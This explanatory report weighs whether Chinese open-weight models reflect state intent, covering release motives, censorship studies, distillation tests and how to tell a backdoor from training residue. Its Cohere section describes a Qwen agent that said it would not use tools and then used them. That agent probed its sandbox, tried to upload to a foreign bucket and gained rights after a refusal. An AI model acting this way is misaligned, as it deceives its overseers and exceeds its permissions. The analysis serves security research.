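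In July 2026, Transformer reported that China was considering tighter export controls on AI models and weights, to stop Western countries from acquiring its technology. Mark Witzke, of the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that China might come to consider its most capable models too dangerous to release openly (Shen, 2026). Reports of possible restrictions therefore support the committees' theory less than they seem to, because a government would impose such limits to cut off customers it had made dependent, but also if it feared hackers or wanted to protect its companies' inventions.

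Restrictions would also have limited effect. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, anyone who had downloaded Qwen3.8-Max could keep running it. Customers would not get later versions, and those who had built products around Qwen might find it expensive to switch. This would give a government some leverage, but less than over a cloud service that it could order a company to turn off.

The official Chinese account also mixes motives. An article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, describes open models as a way for developing countries to get advanced AI cheaply, and explains that companies can still make money from cloud services, software agents and fine-tuning. Companies' release practices also differ. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that the search company Baidu kept its models closed before it began releasing weights. Baidu's change and Alibaba's withheld models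 would be hard to explain if every company had been following the same instruction from the start.

### Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Cohere

Western developers have the same kinds of reasons. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing Meta's Llama models didn't hurt the company's revenue because its business isn't selling access to models, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's closed technology. Those reasons fit Meta's advertising business, though he was defending a policy that had already drawn criticism. Meta's Llama licence requires a separate agreement with any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Very few companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta. Alibaba's older licence has a similar clause with a lower limit, so such a clause isn't by itself a sign of Chinese state strategy.

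Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, and open models give people a reason to buy them. Transformer quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying "Free AI should be great for chips" while defending Chinese open models in July 2026. The remark is believable because it matches the company's interest, and it suggests that Nvidia can gain from the popularity of Qwen as well as its own Nemotron models.

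OpenAI sells access to its strongest models and gives away smaller ones, as Alibaba did until August 2026. It released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, two weeks after the White House published an AI plan in which it encouraged open-weight models and described them as having geostrategic value. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented gpt-oss as an American alternative based on democratic values. The company had announced an open model that spring, before the plan came out, which weakens the case a critic could make from the plan, the timing and the patriotic language that OpenAI was carrying out state strategy. The House committees also want the government to support American open-weight models, and companies that join such a programme would have their own commercial reasons.

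Cohere released the weights of its Command R model in 2024 under a licence that forbids commercial use. Researchers could study the model for free, but businesses had to pay to use it. That licence shows a commercial motive more clearly than Apache 2.0 would, though it also lets Cohere earn a reputation among researchers.

People also argue about the motives of companies that keep their weights secret. Techstrong IT attributes the caution of OpenAI and Anthropic to both commercial pressure and safety concerns. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, has accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Because OpenAI has an interest in selling access, its safety argument is weaker evidence of its motive, though the argument could still be right.

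### What each motive predicts

The table compares the three explanations for Chinese releases. "Several" marks observations that fit more than one of them.

| Evidence | Reputation and recruitment | Market share and sales | State strategy of dependence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | Release it to impress researchers | Sell access, and release it if a rival releases one | Release it so that it spreads widely | Alibaba withheld its Max models until August 2026, which fits sales best |
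| Licence | Free use in return for credit | Free for most users, fees for resellers | Free until users depend on it, then fees | Alibaba and Moonshot ask for credit and fees. **Several:** all three |
| Price | No clear prediction | Low enough to win customers | Low abroad, even at a lasting loss | Prices are low, but Alibaba's are higher abroad. **Several:** sales and, if it sells at a loss, state strategy |
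| Timing | At a conference or with a paper | Soon after a rival's launch | Close to a diplomatic event | Qwen3.8-Max came close to all of these except a paper. **Several:** all three |
| Technical report | Detailed | Enough to attract customers | No clear prediction | Detailed for Qwen 3, which fits **several** (reputation and sales); missing at first for Qwen3.8-Max, which counts against reputation |
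| Funding | No clear prediction | Investors who expect a return | State money, ideally tied to releases | State funds support leading developers, and Moonshot plans to sell shares. **Several:** sales and state strategy |
| Foreign access | Open to everyone | Open to everyone who pays | Open at first, limited later | Beijing has reportedly considered limits. They fit state strategy, but also security fears |

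A developer can have several motives at once, and their mix can change. A company may hope to please the government with a release that it would have made anyway. Moonshot's plan to list its shares in Hong Kong, for example, gives it a stronger reason to charge for Kimi than it had when it was less well known.

### From the state to the company to the model

To show that a company acted for the state, an investigator needs a link between the two, such as an order, funding that depended on the release, or an owner who made the decision. A shared interest isn't enough. Alibaba kept its strongest models closed for 19 months even though official policy favoured open source, so policy alone didn't determine what it did. But Chinese companies have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and informal pressure may leave no document for outsiders to find.

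Inferring a model's behaviour from its developer's motive requires separate evidence. In an April 2026 letter, two House chairmen established neither the motive nor the behaviour when they wrote that American firms using Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* quotes the passage. If "architecture" means the model's design, the claim is hard to support, because Thinking Machines' Inkling has a design like DeepSeek's but does not use DeepSeek's weights.

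Anyone who wanted to make users dependent on a model would also have a reason to make it reliable. If a customer found a backdoor in Qwen, many others would stop using it, which would defeat that purpose. Someone who wanted to sabotage a few targets might accept that risk, but sabotage is a different purpose and would need different evidence.

A developer's motive for releasing a model also doesn't carry over to models that others build from it. Moonshot may have published Kimi K2.5 to win customers, and Beijing may have welcomed the influence. Cursor used the same weights to build Composer 2 because it wanted a better programming assistant to sell. Someone has to test Composer 2 itself to learn whether it writes insecure code.

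## Are a model's political answers evidence of its developer's intent?

Developer intent is easier to document for political censorship than for other behaviours. Chinese law restricts what AI services may tell the public, so a Chinese developer has a known reason to train a model to avoid certain answers, and outsiders can check for this by asking the model questions. It is harder to tell whether the developer trained the model to give a particular answer or the model picked it up from its training text. An answer can also come from a filter on the developer's website instead of the weights.

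### What Chinese rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the country's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before launch.

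*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services registered in 2024. Companies must also prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator announced that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive material. Developers can therefore comply through their choice of data, their training or a filter.

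The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a recommended but not mandatory national standard, gives more detail. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and grew out of a technical document from February 2024, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated it. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance guidance website, the standard lists 31 categories of risk, sets a 5% threshold for contaminated training data, and calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords and at least 2,000 test questions. An earlier version, translated by CSET under the same title, included a separate set of questions for testing when a model refuses to answer.

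The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China. Article 17, as Pan and Xu quote it, covers services, although they write that all Chinese models need government approval before release. A model file on Hugging Face is not a service, and a German company that runs Qwen on its own servers for its staff has no duties under these rules.

The rules can still affect the published weights. Alibaba offers Qwen to the Chinese public, so it needs a version that complies. It could put a filter in front of an unrestricted model or train the restrictions into the weights. If it trains them in, publishing the same weights is cheaper than making a second, unrestricted model. Chinese companies that build public services on Qwen would also find a compliant model more useful. The law therefore gives developers a reason to restrict the weights they publish but doesn't require them to.

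### Refusal, omission and false statement

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They chose topics that the Chinese government is known to censor, such as protests and dissidents, along with 30 less sensitive ones. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

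A model can also censor by leaving something out. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model wrote that the government manages the internet according to law and didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Or it can say something false, as when a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

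Refusals are the best evidence of deliberate restriction, because a model that lacked the information would often guess. The answer about Liu could be such a guess. Censors have removed him from much of the Chinese internet, and a model trained on little text about someone may invent a biography. An omission could come from deliberate training or from a lot of official writing in the training data.

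Pan and Xu counted answers that lacked the key facts as completely inaccurate. DeepSeek's rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 22%, but two of the four Chinese models, Baichuan and ChatGLM, had rates of about 8%, within the American models' range of 6–10%.

The researchers also tested other explanations. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, each model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On less sensitive topics, the gap between the two countries' models shrank, so Chinese models aren't just weaker or more cautious in general. The smaller gap doesn't rule out censored training data, because text collected from the internet lacks the same topics that censors remove from it.

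ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that was released before the Measures took effect, refused least. Pan and Xu call this suggestive but note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it, and they don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the censorship.

### The same petition in Canada and China

For a sharper test, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests as if from ordinary citizens seeking help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing about a policy. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models explicitly refused in English.

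| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. Missing knowledge doesn't explain this well, since a model that can plan a petition in Canada knows enough to plan one in China. In a separate test, software that rephrased requests got the Chinese models to comply with 74.5% of the requests they had first refused in English, so they had been able to do most of what they refused.

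The refusals also matched what political scientists have found about Chinese censors, who tolerate some criticism but suppress attempts to organise people. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help mobilising others and 32.6% of requests for help with solitary research or writing. They even refused 53.7% of requests for help mobilising people in support of the government.

The models were less selective than the censors, however, and refused about 42% of requests for solitary writing critical of the government. They did this even though they could tell criticism from organising. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead, three of the four did so without refusing and correctly labelled 95.2% of the solitary criticism as non-mobilising. Developers may block too much because regulators punish them for blocking too little, but the refusals may also be spillover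 from ordinary safety training.

The American models' 22.9% is relevant to intent because American developers have no duty to follow Chinese content rules, yet their models also refused more often when the request concerned China. The cause, perhaps web text about the dangers of protest there, may also account for part of the Chinese models' rate. Its effect would have to be much stronger in the Chinese models to explain all of their rate.

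### CAISI's test of official narratives

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models tested. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, i-HLS reported. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

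Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. The score in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* is the average share of party talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was close to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. NIST warns that these scores can't be compared with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had added questions.

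CAISI works for a government that calls these models "adversary AI", and the US commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Still, CAISI's main finding matches that of the academic studies. Its scores measure agreement, so a model that refused every question could score close to zero.

Researchers disagree about how much the language of a prompt affects a model's political answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, found DeepSeek more biased in English than in Chinese. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, found almost the same answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese.

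| Test | What it measured | Chinese compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, DeepSeek V3.1 | Answers repeating party narratives | 12% against 5% |
| NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking | Talking points the model agreed with | About 26% against 7% |
| Pan and Xu | Refusals | More in Chinese |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers that avoid helping without refusing | 23.0% against 2.2% |
| *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* | Bias on Taiwan, DeepSeek | Less in Chinese, by 40 percentage points |
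| *Controlling information in the age of AI* | Refusals and official positions | Almost identical |

The tests cover different models, topics and behaviours, which may explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues found that models answering in Chinese often gave heavily qualified answers or pointed to official channels, so counting only refusals understates censorship in Chinese.

The Taiwan study suggests that DeepSeek may have trained its model's English answers to serve as propaganda abroad, though it calls this speculative and says it can't rule out other causes. The argument is weak because someone who treats more bias in Chinese as obedience to domestic law and more bias in English as foreign propaganda will find intent in either result.

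### Is the censorship in the weights?

A user of DeepSeek's website gets the model and whatever filters the company has added. Pan and Xu found that hosted services sometimes shut down and deleted whole conversations, which a downloaded model can't do. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by Alibaba's content filter as refusals, so their refusal rates don't show how often a downloaded copy would refuse.

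To find out whether a model's restrictions are in its weights, a tester has to run the weights on hardware other than the developer's. *R1dacted* (2025), an investigation of "local" censorship in DeepSeek R1, collected about 10,030 English prompts that reliably trigger it. CTGT, a small AI company in San Francisco, also tested DeepSeek V4 Flash in July 2026. When an intermediary service blocked some of its questions, the company ran the weights itself and still found strong censorship. At least some of DeepSeek's restrictions are therefore in the weights.

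### Does distillation pass censorship on?

CTGT mainly wanted to know whether a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs would inherit the censorship. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American model, as the student. To separate censorship about China from general caution, it wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about somewhere else. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that led to mass famine, and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine.

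cgorla's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's own account on a programmers' forum, explains that four AI judges scored every answer from 0 to 100. Their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human ones. On the core political questions, the teacher's scores differed by about 45 points between the Chinese prompts and their matches. Every student stayed within 1 point of its original model. Asked about the detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while the student described evidence of "internment-type facilities", Semafor reported.

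The training data was entirely about finance and contained nothing sensitive about China, so critics on the forum called the result self-evident. CTGT replied that it wanted to know whether a teacher model's traits can spread through unrelated material. Earlier research found that a student model trained only on number sequences could pick up its teacher's preference for owls, but that teacher and student came from the same model family. DeepSeek and gpt-oss come from different families, so CTGT had expected no transfer.

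The study therefore shows that one American model, distilled on finance tasks from one Chinese model, did not pick up its censorship. It doesn't show what happens if the training data includes Chinese politics, where the student would copy the censored answers directly. It also doesn't cover models fine-tuned from Chinese weights, which are far more common than this kind of mixture. Semafor's claim that the findings undercut one of Washington's main concerns is too strong for a test of a single pairing. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese base next.

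CTGT sells distilled models, so it benefits if customers stop worrying about distillation, although Semafor reports that the ones it sells don't use Chinese models. It has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test. DeepSeek's own releases also give CTGT's result some support. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model built on Meta's Llama, and that model gives false answers on sensitive Chinese topics much less often than R1 does.

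### Slants in Western models

Western models have political slants too, and some of those slants come from Chinese state media. A *Nature* study, described in Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026), found Chinese state-controlled material in a public training dataset. The researchers trained Llama 2 further on just 6,400 state-scripted news examples, and the retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

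The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on closed models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus's answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese 88.2% of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84% of the time. Nobody has shown that Anthropic or OpenAI intended this. Ordinary web data can produce a slant towards a government, so a slant alone is weak evidence of intent.

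American models also refuse some political requests. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models, nearly all American. They refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so developers can avoid these refusals.

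Some slants are unrelated to China. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that even American models differed from one another on progressive values. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models refused very often in Russian. It also notes that a refusal need not be censorship, because a model sometimes lacks information about the person.

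### From legal duty to intent

Deliberate training is the most likely explanation for many of the refusals by Chinese models. Chinese developers are legally required to restrict certain topics, and their models refuse requests on those topics far more often than American models do. The refusals also depend on whether a request concerns China and whether it involves organising people, even in support of the government. Absorbing favourable descriptions of China from state media would be unlikely, by itself, to make a model refuse to help with a pro-government rally.

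Censored text probably explains part of the rest, especially omissions, invented facts and a favourable tone, though some of these may be deliberate too. A developer may have chosen to remove articles about Tiananmen Square from its training data, or may have left them out unintentionally by collecting web pages after censors had removed them. The resulting models could give the same answers, and only someone with the developer's data and filtering rules could tell which had happened.

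The inference applies only to the developer that trained the model, not to companies that later fine-tune it, and only to behaviour that the law covers. Political censorship isn't evidence of a backdoor or other hidden functions, because the published rules require companies to restrict content but don't require them to plant security flaws. A backdoor also has to escape notice, whereas anyone can find the censorship by asking about Tiananmen Square.

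A company that obeys one government order might obey another, as some people argue, but that doesn't show that anyone gave a second order. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, makes the more careful point that because the training data is secret, nobody can conclusively rule out hidden flaws in the code a model writes, or a subtle influence of Chinese values on the businesses that use it.

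## When a model does something suspicious, can outsiders tell design from accident?

Chinese content rules help to explain political refusals, but outsiders have to judge insecure code and contact with a developer's servers mainly from the behaviour itself. They have done so for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models, which contacted Alibaba servers that nobody had mentioned, and for DeepSeek-R1, which wrote worse code when a prompt included politically sensitive words. In both cases, most of the researchers who looked closely thought an accident was more likely, but none could rule out design.

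### What Cohere saw

Cohere described an episode from a routine security test in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (26 October 2026). The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose model card doesn't mention any safety tests. Cohere was running it as an agent, meaning that software let it run commands on a computer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the test was CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents do a security analyst's job. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads.

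The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, and then used several. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to a storage bucket (an online folder with its own address) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection.

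An intruder who had just broken into a machine might take the same steps. An engineer checking that a storage service works might also look for a transfer program, send a small file and confirm that it arrived. The string was placeholder text, and Cohere does not claim that any data left its systems.

When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. This is weak evidence about the cause, because Cohere put the rate of the suspicious behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. At that rate, you would expect a normal second run whether the behaviour was designed or accidental.

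### How often would it happen?

Cohere calculated what the rate would mean for a busy service. With 10 million agent actions a week, the sum is:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 attempts a week

This figure is an upper estimate, since the rate was below one in 100,000, but it is uncertain. If Cohere's number rests on a single upload in about 100,000 calls, then under standard statistics for rare events, the true rate could be anywhere from a fortieth of that to more than five times as much, for a weekly total between about 3 and 560. Cohere's calls also came from evaluations, and a company that uses the model to summarise contracts might see a very different rate.

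At this rate, a buyer's own trial would probably miss the behaviour. A team that made 1,000 calls before adopting the model would have about a 1% chance of seeing an upload attempt. It would need about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance.

An attempt also needs a working connection to do harm. Cohere wrote that on a developer's laptop, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". On a server that blocks outgoing traffic, all 100 attempts would fail, as Cohere's did.

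### Cohere's follow-up tests and their critics

Cohere then tried to find out what had set off the upload. It gave the model the beginning of the same command, let it write the rest, and repeated this hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model wrote the internal address from which servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials, although its sandbox contained no live keys.

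When Cohere also added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. An Alibaba file proxy, a server that fetches files on behalf of other machines, was the most common of these. In a separate test, the model tried to create a disk in memory without administrator rights. When the system refused, the model used a Linux trick to give itself those rights in a closed-off part of the machine.

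Critics argued that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it arose unprompted, as The Indian Express reported. The criticism is fair as far as the percentages go. The rate at which a model contacts a suspicious address in ordinary use is the product of two probabilities:

P(address) = P(model starts such a command) × P(address, given that command)

Cohere's follow-up tests measured only the last term. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the model starts such a command in 1 call in 10,000. If 23% of those commands included a suspicious address, that would be about 1 call in 43,000. It is therefore misleading to summarize Cohere's result as "the model uses a suspicious address 23% of the time." This criticism doesn't apply to the original upload attempt, which happened without this help.

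The result of the test for access keys also has an innocent explanation. Programming documentation often uses that internal address in examples, so a model asked to finish a command may write it simply because it is common there. A comparison of four models on the int8 blog also forced them to finish commands. The address appeared in 226 completions, but only four of those went on to request the credentials.

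After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere uploaded to Hugging Face the raw traces (step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did) and a script for repeating the tests. One researcher who analysed the traces concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere replied that it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

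### Cohere's interest and Alibaba's reply

Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI", CNA reported, and those customers could otherwise download Qwen for free. Cohere's post appeared about a week after the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. In it, Cohere asked governments to clarify whether such restrictions also cover models running on government computers. Co-founder Ivan Zhang said he was not asking for full regulation of open-weight models.

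Cohere's interest as a competitor is a reason to check its claims, and it made that easier by publishing its traces. That interest matters more for how Cohere words its claims. The attempted "credential grab" is Cohere's interpretation of a command that returned nothing, and it deserves less weight than the trace itself.

Reuters could not reach Alibaba for comment outside business hours. Neither Cohere's post nor TechCrunch's report of the same day included a response from the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*. Alibaba could settle the matter much more easily than anyone else, by searching its training data and practice environments for the name of the Beijing bucket and publishing what it found.

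### The other server

Since mid-September, before the upload, people using Qwen3.8 models as agents had noticed requests to a different Alibaba Cloud server, in Singapore, that did not appear anywhere in their tasks. These requests were attempts to download files, and they were far more frequent than the upload attempts by Cohere's model. Evidence about the downloads therefore applies to the upload only if the two have the same cause.

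Zenity Labs, a security firm that studies AI agents, repeated Cohere's forced completions 93,000 times under varied conditions. The Singapore address appeared in 253 of 31,000 completions by Qwen3.8-27B, or 0.8%, and in none by two Qwen3.6 models. Colville adds that Zenity found no clear trigger for the requests and suspected an accident in training. A clear trigger would have been the classic sign of a planted backdoor.

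Vals AI, a company that tests models, searched the traces from its earlier evaluations and found requests to the proxy in three Qwen3.8 models and none in the Qwen3.7 models. Many of the web addresses were made up, but they contained dates from the period when the models may have been going through reinforcement learning. A model that had memorised temporary download links from its training would probably reproduce such dates. Vals AI recorded the traces before anyone raised the alarm, so its results are less open to the charge of steering.

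The most detailed test appeared in the forumai newsletter. A team ran Qwen3.8-27B 512 times with the network blocked, and returned a false "access refused" error when the model tried to open a web page. In 74 runs (14.5%), the model then tried the Alibaba proxy. Its reasoning in those runs never mentioned Alibaba, and the Alibaba address appeared only in the command. In about 30 runs it planned to look for a cached copy of the page, in about 30 for a mirror (a duplicate on another site), and in about ten for a proxy of some kind.

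The team then switched off the neurons that seemed to produce the address. Switching them off while the model wrote its reasoning made no difference (17 requests in 128 runs, against 14 without the change), but switching them off while it wrote the command reduced the requests to zero. This suggests that the address is something like a typing habit, which may also explain how Cohere's model could rule out using tools and then use them. It also means that reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to catch such requests.

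None of the 74 unexplained requests to Alibaba contained any part of the page the model was asked to open. But in 47 runs the model sent the page's full address to a public page-reading service run by another company, Jina, and in 42 of those it first named the service in its reasoning. The openly planned requests to Jina are therefore a greater concern for confidential data than the unexplained ones to Alibaba.

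Another rerun, published on the SAI blog, reproduced the made-up addresses in five of 20 runs with Flash-Next and three of 20 with the 27B model, but produced no uploads in 170 runs. The lack of uploads neither confirms nor weakens Cohere's report, because even if each run had included 50 calls, the chance of seeing no upload at Cohere's rate would still have been about 92%.

### Residue or a deliberate function?

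The residue explanation is that the addresses are left over from training. Developers teach models to act as agents through reinforcement learning in thousands of simulated computers. If those computers fetched and stored files through Alibaba's own servers, commands with Alibaba addresses would have succeeded and earned rewards. The model would then keep writing the addresses after release, when they no longer had a purpose. The other explanation is that someone at Alibaba trained the model to "call home", as Cohere put it.

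| Evidence | Expected from residue | Expected from a deliberate function | What testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None, but more requests in tasks that resemble the practice ones | Often a particular phrase or setting, so that tests miss it | No clear trigger; failed web requests bring the behaviour on |
| Destination | Servers used in training, even if the exact address is wrong or dead | A working server that the developer controls | Alibaba's servers, with many invented addresses |
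| Data sent | Test strings, or nothing | The user's files, keys or messages | A test string in the upload; nothing from the page in the proxy requests |
| Related models | Models trained in the same environments | Whichever models the developer chose | Qwen3.8 models, but not the 3.6 or 3.7 models tested |

The destination and the data are the most useful rows. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Beijing address did not exist and that someone else could claim it. It would have been a strange choice for espionage, since the files would go nowhere until someone, not necessarily Alibaba, created the bucket. It is a security problem whatever the cause, because a criminal who registered the name could receive later uploads.

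The last row hardly helps tell design from accident, since Alibaba could have introduced a deliberate function in Qwen3.8 just as easily as a new set of practice environments. Alibaba's ownership of both servers hardly helps either, because engineers at an Alibaba lab would naturally use the company's cloud, and spies there might too.

The int8 comparison, in which each model finished 100,000 commands, offers a partial check on that last point. Qwen3.5-9B named Alibaba Cloud 13 times as often as GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model whose developer has no cloud business of its own. But it also named OpenAI's address about as often as Alibaba's, and Alibaba presumably didn't plant OpenAI's address. The comparison shows how easily Qwen models pick up addresses from their data, but it used an older model, so it doesn't show where the Qwen3.8 requests came from.

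A careful designer could have avoided every clue in the table by making a deliberate function look like residue. Nobody can rule this out, but such a design would produce the same observations as an accident, so those observations aren't evidence for it either.

### How far one finding should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

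The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the behaviour was designed, divided by the probability of the same finding if the behaviour was an accident. The numbers in the example below are illustrative.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that Alibaba built a call-home function into Qwen3.8, or odds of 1 to 99. They then learn that the model contacted an Alibaba server without being asked. They estimate a 60% chance that outsiders would have noticed this if the function existed, and a 20% chance if it didn't, since models trained on Alibaba's computers might well pick up the company's addresses. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9%.

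Next they learn that testers looked for a trigger and found none. Triggers can be hard to find, so this result might have a probability of 45% even if the model has a deliberate function. If the probability is 90% without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the odds of a deliberate function fall to 1.5 to 99, a probability of about 1.5%.

| Starting belief | After the server contact (ratio 3) | After testers find no trigger (ratio 0.5) |
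|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% |

Two people can agree on every fact and every ratio and still reach estimates of 1.5% and 60%, because they started far apart and the evidence is too weak to bring them together. Much of the argument over Qwen is like this. A Canadian rival or an American official doesn't start with the same view of Chinese companies as a programmer who has seen many models invent web addresses.

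Nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model by August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises a report by Viola Zhou for the news site Rest of World. That supports a low starting estimate of the probability of a backdoor, but not an extremely low one, since a well-made backdoor would be hard to document.

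Stronger evidence would have a much larger ratio. Suppose testers found a phrase that made the model send the user's files to a working server that Alibaba controlled. If the probability of this finding were 50% with a deliberate function and 0.05% without one, the ratio would be 1,000, and someone who had put the chance of a deliberate function at 1% should raise it to about 91%. No published evidence about Qwen3.8 is nearly this strong.

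Multiplying the separate ratios is valid only if the findings are independent. Zenity, Vals AI and forumai all studied the same behavior, so their three reports that the requests look accidental are weaker evidence than three independent reports would be.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In November 2025, CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reported behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 that, unlike the Qwen requests, had something like a trigger. Its researchers asked the model to write code and varied the background information in the prompt. They ran the published weights themselves, so website filters did not affect the results.

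When prompts had no sensitive words, 19% of R1's answers contained code with serious security flaws. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, or about 8 more flawed answers per 100. CrowdStrike described it as almost 50%, and its headline claim was "up to" 50%. Researchers who try many combinations and lead with the largest effect tend to overstate the typical one.

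R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, in about 45% of cases. It sometimes worked out a full plan in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike compared this to a kill switch built into the weights.

A saboteur would gain little from the insecure code, though it looks like sabotage because the victims would be groups that Beijing regards as hostile and an ordinary test of the model's programming would not mention them. A Tibetan organisation would still get code without serious flaws nearly three-quarters of the time, and everyone else would already get flawed code in nearly a fifth of answers. A saboteur would also not want the model to refuse requests about the Falun Gong outright, since refusals draw attention to the subject.

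CrowdStrike said it could not determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that the insecure code might be an unintended effect of political training. If DeepSeek taught the model to react negatively to certain subjects, the model may have learned to associate words such as "Tibet" with bad behaviour in general, including bad programming. Other researchers had shown the reverse effect earlier in 2025, when models fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment.

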